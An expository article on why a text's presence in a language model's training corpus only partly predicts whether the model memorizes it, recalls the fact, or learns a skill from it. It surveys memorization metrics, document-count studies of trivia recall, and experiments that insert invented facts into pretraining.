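# Why presence in training data does not predict what a language model learned

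## Three senses in which a model can learn from its training text

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. Developers train it on a corpus, a body of text that today runs to trillions of words from web pages, books, scientific papers and program code. The trained model can repeat some of that text exactly and answer questions about some of what it describes, but can do neither with the rest. Researchers who compare a model with its corpus find that an item's presence in the corpus is only a partial guide to whether the model has learned it.

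### How pretraining works

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Software first cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a vocabulary of about 128,000 of them for the two models it describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At each position in the text the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

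$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Such products are tiny, so people work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative values mean that the model finds the text less likely. The loss, $L$, is the average log probability per token with the sign reversed. Training lowers it by moving the parameters $\theta$ a little at a time:

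$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved, and the learning rate $\eta$ keeps the step small. Production systems process the gradient further before applying it, but the principle is the same.

Each training step uses a large batch of text. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two DeepSeek models, took 75.5 million tokens per step for most of its training and 32 trillion in all, which comes to more than 400,000 steps. A passage of 100 tokens therefore makes up about one part in 755,000 of the text behind a single adjustment. Whatever it leaves behind is a slight change to the model's parameters, which later steps change again to suit other text. The procedure doesn't store documents individually or check afterwards that the model learned their content. Nor is the document the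 unit of training, since developers pack documents from different sources together into long sequences.

A language model is too small to store all its training text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining data of Olmo 3 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, at 5.93 trillion tokens, or 23.7 terabytes. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up about 14 gigabytes, some 1,700 times less. Ordinary compression shrinks text only several-fold, so the compressed text still wouldn't fit.

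An exposure is one use of a given text or fact in training. A text can have far fewer exposures than a fact it contains. For example, a particular sentence that gives Dante's birthplace may occur once in the corpus, while thousands of other sentences also mention where he was born.

### One passage, three tests

Suppose the corpus contains this sentence: "Dante Alighieri was born in Florence in 1265 and died in Ravenna in 1321, at the age of 56." A model might learn the wording, the fact that Dante was born in Florence, or a little about how to calculate ages from dates.

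One sense is verbatim memorization, the ability to continue a training text word for word when given its beginning. Researchers measure it by splitting a training text into a prefix and a suffix, giving the model the prefix, and comparing its output with the suffix. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) drew 100,000 sequences at each of several lengths from the Pile, a public training corpus, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence, and counted the sequence as memorized only if the model produced all 50 exactly. Researchers usually generate the output with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step and so gives a single answer per prompt.

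A softer score is possible too. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, prompted with 32 tokens and recorded the fraction of the next 32 that matched, position by position:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\mathbf{1}\left(S_{32+i}=G_{32+i}\right)$$

where $S$ is the training sequence and $G$ the greedy output. A full score of 1 means verbatim memorization; formal definitions for rare strings add conditions on how often the text occurred. One of their invented examples concerns a patient called Jane Doe who lives in the United States. A continuation that gets her first name, her pronoun and her country wrong still scores 0.7, because the words in between match. Closeness of wording is a poor proxy for having the facts right.

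Factual recall is the ability to answer a question about a fact without looking it up, in wording that differs from the training text. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) said that a model knows a fact if it can fill in the blank in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". They scored models by how highly they ranked the right word within a fixed vocabulary of about 21,000. This definition is useful because anyone can repeat the test, but it has two weaknesses. Petroni and colleagues found that rewording the sentence could make the result better or worse, so they treated their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. A correct answer may also be weak evidence of knowledge. *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?* (2022) found that models of that generation relied more on words that are close together and often co-occur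 than on the words that determine the answer. A model could fill in "Florence" just because the name so often appears near Dante's. If it also wrongly answers "Florence" when asked where he died, its first answer is little evidence that it knows where he was born.

In most current tests, the model answers a plain question without documents or a search engine, either in its own words or by picking from several choices. The format affects the result. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the abilities to recall a fact and to recognize it emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes.

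Skill is the ability to apply a rule or procedure to cases that were not in the training text. For the Dante sentence, a tester would invent a painter who was born in March 1402 and died in May 1471, and ask for her age at death. Because she is invented, the answer, 69, cannot come from a document about her. The tester has to guarantee that the cases are new, which gets harder once a set of test problems has been public for years, because copies of the problems appear on the web and are then collected into corpora.

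A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. One model might complete the sentence word for word from "Dante Alighieri was born in", yet give the wrong city when asked where the author of the *Divine Comedy* came from, and be unable to subtract one year from another. A second might answer Florence however the question is phrased, because the fact appeared in many other training texts, but continue the prefix in different words and get the painter's age wrong. For a third, the sentence might have been one of millions of examples that helped it learn arithmetic. That model gets the painter's age right but can't reproduce the sentence or name the birthplace.

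### Four ways in which presence and learning come apart

A complete list of a corpus would record whether an item is present, how many times, and where, including when it was used in training. Whether the model learned the item depends on the result of a stated test on the trained model, and a different test can give a different answer.

Models don't learn most of their training text, at least not word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that models seldom memorize sequences with few duplicates in the corpus. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites work on membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. These methods barely beat random guessing on Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and data order are public. The weak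 results don't prove that a text had no effect on the model, partly because texts inside and outside the corpus are often too similar to tell apart easily, but they are hard to reconcile with a model that retains most of its training text. Models can also fail to learn facts that the corpus states plainly. *The Future of Facts* cites experiments in which further training on "A is B" did not teach a model "B is A".

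A model can also learn an item that is absent from its training text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes a model of 304 million parameters that had memorized 76,648 sequences of 50 tokens. After the researchers removed every exact occurrence of these sequences from the corpus and trained again from scratch, the new model still completed about 48% of them. With a stricter filter that also removed text sharing any run of five tokens with a sequence, the share fell to under 2%. A search for exact matches misses near-copies from which a model can assemble the same string, so "absent" needs a definition as much as "learned" does. Tests of skills create this mismatch between presence and learning by design, because they use only cases that the corpus lacks.

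Sometimes a model has learned an item but does not produce it. Greedy decoding takes only the most probable token at each step, so it may miss a memorized passage that is slightly less probable. If each random sample has a 1% chance of producing the passage, the chance that at least one of 100 samples does so is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, while greedy decoding may miss it every time. Xiong and colleagues cite a finding that randomized decoding nearly doubles the risk of leaking memorized text. Log probabilities can also reveal learning that does not appear in the model's answers. Suppose the correct answer is "Florence", and its probability rises from 0.02 at one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training) to 0.20 at a later one, while "Rome" remains the most probable answer at both. The model's top answer is equally wrong both times, but the log probability of "Florence" has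 risen from −3.9 to −1.6. A model may even have encoded a fact firmly and still answer wrongly, so researchers test encoding and recall separately.

In the remaining mismatch, a model learns an item in one sense but not in another. In the best direct demonstration, *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write up fictional events in two forms: a structured sheet listing the people, places and details, and ordinary documents in five styles, such as news reports and blog posts. They then trained existing models further on a mixture of 5% fiction and 95% real web text and tested them on multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents. Training on the sheets drove the loss on them to nearly zero, so the models had almost memorized the text, but it produced the smallest gain on the questions. Training on the varied documents produced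 a much larger gain, well before the strongest models could recite them.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of uniform wording, because there were far fewer sheets than documents and each sheet appeared many more times in training. Scores also rose on questions about events that the researchers had held out of training, which suggests that some of the gain came from learning the style of the fictional material rather than its facts.

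Factual recall also differs more than skill between models of different sizes. *DeepSeek-V4* describes one pretraining corpus for both of its models, which trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. After pretraining alone, Flash (284 billion parameters) and Pro (1.6 trillion) scored 90.8 and 92.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. On SimpleQA Verified, which asks short factual questions, they scored 30.1 and 55.2. The GSM8K scores are too close to the maximum to allow a large gap, but on the harder MATH benchmark, where the models scored 57.4 and 64.5, the gap was still only 7.1 points, compared with 25.1 on SimpleQA Verified. A list of the corpus would be nearly identical for both models, so it could not show that Pro answers almost twice as many of the factual questions correctly.

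### The recipe fixes the model, but nobody can read the result off it

In principle, the corpus and the full training recipe together determine the final parameters. That recipe includes the design of the network, the random starting values, the order of the text, the batch sizes, the learning rate at every step, and even the order in which the chips add numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds, so a different order of addition gives a slightly different sum. *DASH* (2026) measured differences of around one part in ten thousand between the gradients of supposedly identical runs on ordinary software, and none once the software fixed the order of operations. DeepSeek built its training software to avoid such differences too.

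The random seed used in training appears to have little effect on a model's overall behaviour. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten training runs with different seeds at each of five model sizes and found them largely stable, with some exceptions. This finding concerns broad properties such as benchmark performance, and two runs with the same average score can still differ in which sentences they retain.

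It is hard to predict whether a model will learn a particular item without training it. Developers can forecast a large model's overall loss fairly well from smaller models. In 2023 Biderman, Prashanth and their co-workers tried to do the same for individual sequences, using small Pythia models to predict what the version with 12 billion parameters would memorize. When the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had memorized a sequence, the large one had too in 95.6% of cases. But these sequences made up only 19.7% of what the large model memorized. Even a model more than half its size missed a fifth. Early checkpoints of the large model also missed many sequences. One saved about a sixth of the way through training had memorized half of them, and checkpoints did not reach nine-tenths until roughly 86% of the way through, when most of the computation was already done. Checking after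 training also takes a lot of computation, because running the whole corpus through the finished model once takes about a third as much as training did.

Three years on, *Position* still lists this as an open problem. Repetition and the point in training at which a text appears both help predict memorization, but the evidence on timing is mixed. The paper cites one result in which models absorb new text most readily 10 to 20% of the way through training, and another in which memorization spikes at the end. *Don't Forget!* (2026), which traces the influence of individual training steps in Pythia, finds that a large fraction of memorization happens very early, before the models can generalize even at a basic level.

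## Counting the documents behind trivia questions

The obvious thing to check for factual recall is how often each fact appears in the corpus. A few facts appear in hundreds of thousands of documents, but most appear rarely and make up the long tail. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) were among the first to measure on a large scale how a model's answers depend on that count. The work dates from 2022 and its models are obsolete, but later studies still use its method.

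### How to count a fact

Documents can state the same fact in many ways, so Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention both of the things the fact connects. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?" they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. They found the mentions with an entity linker, a program that finds names in text and matches each to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" count as the same person. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

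The questions came from two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. If a question had several accepted answers, the researchers used the most common entity among them. They then paired the answer entity with the entity in the question that co-occurred with it most often. They dropped questions in which the linker found no entity. They also dropped questions with a count of zero, because they thought a zero was probably a linking error, so the study doesn't cover facts that are missing from the corpus.

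A document that mentions Dante and Florence may not say that he was born there. To check how often the counted documents were useful, the researchers drew 300 TriviaQA questions, picked one counted document at random for each, and read it. They found that 33% of the documents held enough information to answer the question. Another 27% held something relevant, such as a page that names the architect of the Chrysler Building when the question also depends on its being the tallest brick building of 1930. The other 40% didn't help. If the share of unhelpful documents is about the same for rare and common facts, it reduces every count by about the same factor, and a trend across powers of ten still holds. The problem is more serious for a single question, because a count of ten might include five documents that state the answer or none.

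Still, counting the documents that mention both entities is clearly better than counting those that mention just one. The number of documents that mention Dante, or that mention Florence, also correlates with accuracy, but only because common names tend to appear alongside other names more often. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither single-name count was related to accuracy.

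The models then answered the questions from memory, after seeing four example questions with answers. The largest was BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters. It answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when around 10 documents linked the question to its answer, and more than 55% when around 10,000 did. On questions with more than 100,000 such documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which trained on the same corpus.

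### Are rare facts just harder?

Questions about rare facts might be hard for reasons unrelated to the corpus, so Kandpal and colleagues first checked how people did on them. Five annotators had answered each of a set of Natural Questions, and the researchers scored each annotator against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, while the models did worst on them. But the annotators could see the background text, so the comparison tested reading, not memory. The result makes it unlikely that rare questions are confusingly worded, but it can't show whether rare facts would be harder to remember.

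The researchers also tested the GPT-Neo models with the relevant Wikipedia passage in the prompt. The models improved greatly, especially on questions about rare facts, which they had failed to answer from memory. Their accuracy now fell slightly as the document count rose, as it had for people.

Even when a model is given the relevant passage, it may still rely on what it learned in training. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 texts on famous subjects with invented names, dates and numbers, leaving the structure and the reasoning behind each question unchanged. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the rewriting, all nine models they tested did worse on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate, went from 95.7% to 92.3% over all questions. The models gave the real-world answer in only 1.0 to 3.2% of their failures on these reasoning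 questions, so familiarity apparently helps a model work with a text in some way that a recall test would miss. The main comparison is between very famous names and invented ones, so it can't show how the benefit grows with frequency in between. In any case, a penalty for unfamiliar names would have lowered GPT-Neo's scores on rare questions, and it did best on those once it had the passage.

Kandpal and colleagues made the most direct check by deleting documents and retraining. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of English web pages. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document counted for those questions, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many documents, and about as badly as the first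 on those that had few.

Deleting the documents made little difference for rare facts because the first model, which had trained on them, already failed most of those questions. This limits the experiment, but it also shows that for most of these facts, training on the documents left the model hardly better off than one that never saw them.

The experiment supports a causal link for common facts, but it has one weakness. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse in general. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model would do worse on those questions too. A third model, trained on C4 with a random 30% removed, would have separated the effect of deleting those documents from the effect of training less.

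*NanoKnow* (2026) sorts questions by whether the corpus supports an answer at all, which the zero-count rule had ruled out. FineWeb-Edu, an open collection of educational web pages, provides verifiable support for the answers to over 66% of Natural Questions and over 71% of the questions in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set. This support was not enough to ensure recall in the small open models that the researchers tested, called nanochat, which reliably recalled answers that appeared often but needed outside documents for rare ones. Even with such documents in the prompt, the models did better on questions whose answers had been in their training text, which fits the *MemoReason* result.

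One forecast from the 2022 work has held up poorly. Among Natural Questions with fewer than 100 documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the line and concluded that a BLOOM model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters, about 600,000 times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has, to match people on such questions. But the line came from one family of models trained on one corpus with one recipe, and frontier models have since been found to encode most rare Wikipedia facts, though they don't always produce them when asked.

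### A formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined model size and frequency in a single formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "Energy" down to "School dropout prevention in rural areas", and checked the 8,913 references the models returned. A verification service scored each reference by comparing its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with public databases, raising the score for matches and lowering it for contradictions. The researchers multiplied each reference's score by a rating of its relevance to the topic to get a quality value between 0 and 1.

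The main analysis uses 16 dense models, meaning models that use all their parameters for every token, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. The fitted formula is

$$\text{quality}=\sigma\left(1.48\,\log_{10}P+0.46\,\log_{10}S-5.19\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters (in billions, the unit in which these constants give sensible values) and $S$ measures how much literature a topic has. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and its S-shaped curve is called a sigmoid. It is flat at the bottom, where small models fill a template with invented details, steepest in the middle, and flat again near the top. One model at the bottom, Llama 3.2 1B, gave nine references for political science, of which eight were the same book from 1971 with different years of publication.

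Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with an account of how networks might store facts. A network has fewer independent directions in its internal space than it has facts to store, so the facts have to share directions, an arrangement known as superposition. Reading out one fact then picks up interference from the others. With $N$ usable dimensions, two random directions overlap by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, and the model recalls a fact only when its signal is stronger than this noise. Suppose that $N$ grows as a power of model size, $P^{g}$, and that a fact's signal grows as a power of its frequency, $f^{b}$. Suppose also that the $k$-th most frequent fact within a topic has a frequency proportional to $S^{\delta}k^{-z}$, so that a few facts are very common and most are rare. Setting signal equal to noise gives the rank $k^*$ of the last fact that the model can still recall:

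$$\left(S^{\delta}k^{-z}\right)^{b}=P^{-g/2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad k^{*}\propto P^{\,g/(2zb)}\,S^{\,\delta/z}$$

The logarithm of $k^*$ is therefore a weighted sum of $\log P$ and $\log S$, which is the expression inside the brackets of the fitted formula. The sigmoid is a convenient way to keep the result between 0 and 1, and does not follow from the argument. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their data are consistent with this account but don't rule out others, and that they can't check its individual assumptions.

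Model size and the topic's coverage in the literature together explain 60% of the variance in quality across the 16 models and 24 topics. Model size alone explains 42%, and coverage adds 18%. Within single model families, the two variables explain between 74% and 94%, although two of the four families have only three models each. In the full set of 38 models, better-covered topics tended to have better references for 37 of them.

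In the middle of the range, a straight line is a fair approximation to the formula. For Llama models, quality rises by about 0.22 with every tenfold increase in parameters, and across families it rises by about 0.08 with every tenfold increase in a topic's literature. (The sigmoid at its steepest gives 0.37 and 0.12. The straight lines are flatter because they also cover the ends of the curve.) Llama 3.1 8B has an average quality of 0.32. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters is 8.75 times as large, or 0.94 powers of ten, so it should score about $0.32+0.94\times0.22\approx0.53$. "Malaria prevention" has 13,463 scholarly works and "Insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria" has 1,331, a factor of ten fewer, so references on bed nets should score about 0.08 lower. To match the gain from a tenfold larger model, a topic's literature would have to grow by $0.22/0.08\approx2.8$ powers of ten,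 or to roughly 600 times as many works.

Smith and colleagues tested two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 scored 0.61 and Llama 3.3 scored 0.45. The formula predicts 0.53 for both, almost exactly halfway between the two scores, because both of its variables have the same values for the two models.

In the formula, $S$ counts the scholarly works in OpenAlex, a public index of research, whose titles or abstracts match the topic. This is only an indirect measure of training data, because Smith and colleagues had no access to the training text of any model they tested. They assume that topics with more papers also take up more of the corpus. That is plausible, but a developer may have filtered or repeated parts of the scholarly literature, and OpenAlex would not show this. A larger literature also contains more separate facts as well as more mentions of the same ones.

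The study had each model list any ten references on a topic, rather than testing it on particular papers. Those were presumably the references it could recall best, so the score describes the model's strongest material on that topic. Among the real papers listed, the median citation count was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which suggests that larger models can recall less-cited papers. These medians don't show whether either model could produce any given paper with 806 citations.

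Two other points affect how far the numbers can be trusted. First, one of the researchers co-founded the verification service, so his colleagues validated it without his ratings. They found that it never passed an invented reference as real in the 301 human ratings they compared it with. Second, estimates of the model size needed for obscure topics can extrapolate far beyond any model in the fit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on dropout prevention in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues calculate that a dense model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic, although the rounded constants they publish give about 33 trillion.

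### Thresholds and exceptions

If frequency controls what a model can recall, there might be some number of appearances after which a fact is safely stored. The closest thing to such a number comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, who looked inside models instead of at their answers. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", its middle layers represent Miles Davis as a list of numbers, $s$, and its last layer holds another list, $o$, from which it produces "trumpet". For some relations one simple map,

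$$o\approx Ws+b,$$

works for almost every musician and instrument. The relation then has a linear representation. To test for one, the researchers used the map to edit the numbers for Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar", and recorded how often such edits worked. They treated a success rate above 90% as nearly perfect.

For OLMo-7B, an open model whose exact training batches are public, relations passed this mark once their subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. GPT-J, with six billion parameters, needed about 2,000 and OLMo-1B about 4,000. In the OLMo models, the threshold held at early and late checkpoints. Passing it depended on the number of joint appearances so far, although models can also forget facts between exposures.

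These are averages over whole relations, such as all countries with their largest cities, so they don't show how many times a particular fact must appear. They also aren't minimums for recall. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, though star and constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Its representation of that relation was far from linear, with a success rate of 44%. The model evidently got those answers some other way, which Merullo and colleagues don't identify.

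They also tried the reverse, estimating from a model's internal representations how often a name appears in its corpus. For single names, the estimates were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. For pairs of names, they were barely better than always guessing the average. Some individual estimates were far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the estimate was 5,826 when based on her being Prince William's mother and 131 when based on her being Prince Harry's mother.

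Raw co-occurrence also ignores how distinctive a pairing is. "Ohio" appears in millions of passages about all sorts of things, and most of them do not mention its capital. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, built a measure that takes this into account. Let $P(s)$ be the share of documents that mention the subject, $P(o)$ the share that mention the answer, and $P(s,o)$ the share that mention both. Their measure starts from

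$$I(s,o)=P(s,o)\,\log\frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}$$

The fraction compares how often the two appear together with how often they would be expected to by chance. Jiang and colleagues take the logarithm of $I$, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and raise the result to the power $1+1/\log_2\Phi$, where $\Phi$ is the number of parameters. For BLOOM-176B that power is about 1.03, so model size changes the measure only slightly.

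They tested the measure on 24 models and 12,671 facts of 15 kinds, such as birthplaces and capitals. For every fact, each model completed 20 differently worded sentences 20 times each. A model's accuracy on a fact is the share of those 400 completions that contained the right answer. Wording also affected accuracy here. One 13-billion-parameter model completed birthplaces correctly 18.6% of the time with one phrasing and 28.2% with another.

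For models with more than a billion parameters, the new measure explains over 70% of the variance in accuracy ($R^2>0.7$). For the largest Pythia model, it explains 76% of the variance among the fifth of facts with the lowest co-occurrence, while a simple count explains 5%. So information about the corpus can account for at least some of the variance that a simple count doesn't explain.

Jiang and colleagues also list four facts that defy the simple count:

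| Fact | Passages with subject | Passages with answer | Passages with both | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csepel SC has its headquarters in Budapest | 398 | 748,860 | 172 | 65.5% |
| Liis Lemsalu is a citizen of Estonia | 307 | 967,207 | 160 | 57.0% |
| The capital of Ohio is Columbus | 11,894,303 | 3,718,483 | 1,210,957 | 19.3% |
| Paris is located in Europe | 20,902,571 | 59,408,155 | 3,761,610 | 4.3% |

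The Paris case is partly a fault of the test, because "France" is a correct way to continue "Paris is located in". The other three cases are harder to blame on the test. Budapest appears in 43% of the passages that mention Csepel SC, a sports club, while Columbus appears in only 10% of those that mention Ohio.

The new measure still gets these cases wrong. Relative to chance, Csepel SC and Budapest appear together about 21 times as often as Ohio and Columbus do. But the formula multiplies the logarithm of each pair's ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence by $P(s,o)$, which is about 7,000 times larger for Ohio and Columbus. With the counts in the table, $I$ is therefore more than a thousand times larger for that pair. The measure predicts higher accuracy for Ohio's capital, which the model usually gets wrong, than for the Csepel SC fact, which it usually gets right.

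### Rates and items

One objection is that frequency predicts knowledge rather well, so a complete list of the corpus would tell us most of what we want to know. The trend appears across model families, corpora and question sets, and deleting documents lowers accuracy on common facts. Formulas with only a few variables explain 60 to 90% of the variance. A developer who wants to know whether a model will be more reliable on malaria prevention or on bed nets can get a useful answer without running the model.

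Even if all of that is true, we still can't tell which facts the model knows. The counting studies predict rates, the share of a group of facts that a model gets right. Suppose a model answers 55% of the questions in a group correctly, and we know only that each question belongs to the group. Our best guess for every question is that the model knows the answer, which is wrong for 45% of them. If the rate is 25%, our best guess is that the model doesn't know any of the answers, which is wrong for the quarter that it does know. Predicting the rate more precisely doesn't help, because we would make the same guesses in the first group whether we knew that the rate was exactly 55.0% or only that it was more than half.

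A high $R^2$ can hide this, because researchers often calculate it on group averages. If a model knows 5% of the facts in one group, 15% in the next, and so on up to 95% in the tenth, a formula that predicts every rate exactly has an $R^2$ of 1 on the averages. For individual facts, each of which the model either knows or doesn't, the total variance is 0.25 if the groups are equally large, and the variance between groups is 0.0825. The formula therefore explains only a third of the total variance, and using it to guess whether the model knows each fact gives the wrong answer for a quarter of them. If the rates run only from 25% to 55% in steps of ten points, the formula explains about 5% of the variance.

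*Beyond Scaling* calculates $R^2$ across groups of questions with similar values of the measure, but calculates squared error on individual questions. For GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, replacing the simple count with the new measure raises $R^2$ from 0.59 to 0.84, but the typical error on a single question (the square root of the mean squared error) falls only from 29 percentage points to 27. For BLOOM-176B, the typical error is still about 25 points with the new measure, on facts where the model's average accuracy is 19%.

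Frequency can settle individual cases where the rate is very close to 0 or 100%. For example, nobody needs to test a current frontier model to find out whether it knows the capital of France. Frequency can't settle the cases in between, which include most trivia for BLOOM and the literature on rural school dropout even for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

A list that also recorded how each document words a fact and what text surrounds it might narrow the gap, and the success of *Beyond Scaling* with rare facts suggests that such details are informative. But counting studies don't control how facts appear in the training data, and a fact that appears often also tends to appear in more kinds of documents and more varied wording. To measure the effect of one more appearance, researchers have to control how often a fact appears in the training data.

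## Invented facts inserted during training

Researchers can control how often a fact appears by making it up. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars led by a prime minister called Zorgon. They inserted these passages into the pretraining of OLMo and tested the model after every training step. No other document mentioned Zorgon, so the researchers knew exactly when the model was trained on each fact.

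### How the insertion worked

OLMo's developers published its training batches, its checkpoints and the internal state of its optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Chang and colleagues could therefore resume pretraining almost as it originally ran. They resumed from three checkpoints, which had been trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. Each step used 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, and an inserted passage took up part of one sequence.

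Forty of the passages appeared once. Another forty appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 steps apart. The remaining forty also appeared ten times at that spacing, but in a different paraphrase each time. Ordinary pretraining then continued for 1,500 steps.

The test consisted of 1,800 unfinished sentences, 15 for each passage. Of each 15, five came straight from the passage. In one, Mars "underwent significant political reform under", and the correct ending was "Zorgon's leadership". Five more reworded those sentences but kept the endings, and the last five could be completed only by combining several sentences of the passage. The researchers recorded the log probability of each correct ending. They never had the model write an answer, so the experiment can't show when a model would begin to answer correctly.

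### A jump, then a slow loss

The log probability of the correct endings jumped after every exposure, then gradually fell. The jump was largest for sentences taken from the passage, smaller for reworded ones, and smallest for those that combined several sentences.

Each jump took several steps to complete because OLMo's optimizer uses momentum, which spreads the effect of a gradient over many updates. The effect shrinks by 10% per step, so after 50 steps only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%, is left. Chang and colleagues therefore looked for the peak within 50 steps of each exposure. Let $\ell(q;\theta)$ be the log probability of the right ending to test sentence $q$ when the model has parameters $\theta$. If exposure number $i$ happens at step $t_i$ and the peak comes at step $t_i^*$, the effectivity of that exposure is

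$$\mathcal{E}(q,i)=\ell(q;\theta_{t_i^*})-\ell(q;\theta_{t_i})$$

An effectivity of 0.7 means that the exposure roughly doubled the probability of the right ending.

Retainability is the share of the total gain that remains $t$ steps after the peak that follows the last exposure, number $N$:

$$\mathcal{R}(q,t)=\frac{\ell(q;\theta_{t_N^*+t})-\ell(q;\theta_{\text{pre}})}{\ell(q;\theta_{t_N^*})-\ell(q;\theta_{\text{pre}})}$$

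Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ denotes the parameters just before the first exposure to the passage. Retainability starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the log probability returns to its value before that exposure.

Plotted against the logarithm of $t$, average retainability fell along a nearly straight line, so each tenfold increase in elapsed steps removed about the same share of the gain. Chang and colleagues call this a power law. Strictly, a quantity that follows a power law, $t^{-a}$, never reaches zero, whereas their line does:

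$$\mathcal{R}(t)\approx a\,\log_{10}\frac{\tau}{t}$$

The constant $a$ is the share lost with every tenfold increase in time, and $\tau$ is the time at which nothing remains. The researchers infer a "learnability threshold" from $\tau$. If a fact's exposures are further apart than this threshold, each gain disappears before the next exposure, and the model never accumulates enough to produce the answer, however long it trains. They propose that this is why models fail on the long tail.

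For the 500-billion-token checkpoint of OLMo-7B, with identical repeats and test sentences taken from the passage, $a$ was 0.25 and $\tau$ was about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. But the measurements stop about 1,500 steps after the last exposure, so this estimate of $\tau$ relies on extending the line to about 17 times the measured period. If forgetting slows down after the measurements stop, every exposure might have a small lasting effect and there might be no hard threshold. Chang and colleagues also caution that the true threshold may differ from their estimates and probably varies between kinds of facts.

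### Two facts with different gaps

Suppose the right answer to a question starts with a probability of 1%, each exposure adds 1 to its log probability, and each addition fades separately, with $a=0.25$ and $\tau=25{,}000$ steps. The separate fading is a simplification, because the researchers measured the fading after ten exposures together.

One fact recurs every 1,000 steps. At its second exposure, $0.25\times\log_{10}(25{,}000/1{,}000)\approx0.35$ of the first gain is left, so the new gain starts from a higher level. At the third, 0.27 of the first gain and 0.35 of the second remain, a total of 0.62. The total keeps growing until the oldest gains have faded completely, after about 25 exposures. From then on, the fact's log probability moves between 2.44 and 3.44 above its starting point, so its probability ranges from about 11% to 31%. That could make the fact the model's top answer if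 many wrong answers share the remaining probability.

Another fact recurs every 50,000 steps. Each exposure raises the probability from 1% to 2.7%, but it falls back to 1% by the next exposure. A run of 500,000 steps includes about ten exposures, and the tenth has no more lasting effect than the first.

On the same assumptions, a gap somewhat shorter than the threshold doesn't help much. If a fact recurs every 10,000 steps, the model never has more than 0.12 of a single gain left when the next exposure comes. Learning depends on how often the fact recurs relative to how fast it fades, so no fixed number of documents can guarantee it. One exposure per 105 billion tokens means about 14 exposures in a run of 1.5 trillion tokens and about 300 in a run of 32 trillion. Real exposures also come at uneven intervals, and experiments with the Hubble models test what happens when the copies fall in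 different parts of a run.

*When to Review* (2026) gives more direct evidence that timing matters. Its models trained on new text while revisiting old text on a schedule like those in flashcard programs. They retained more old knowledge than models that revisited old text uniformly, especially at the smaller of the two model sizes. Revisiting whatever text was currently hardest for the model, without a schedule, worked less well for retention.

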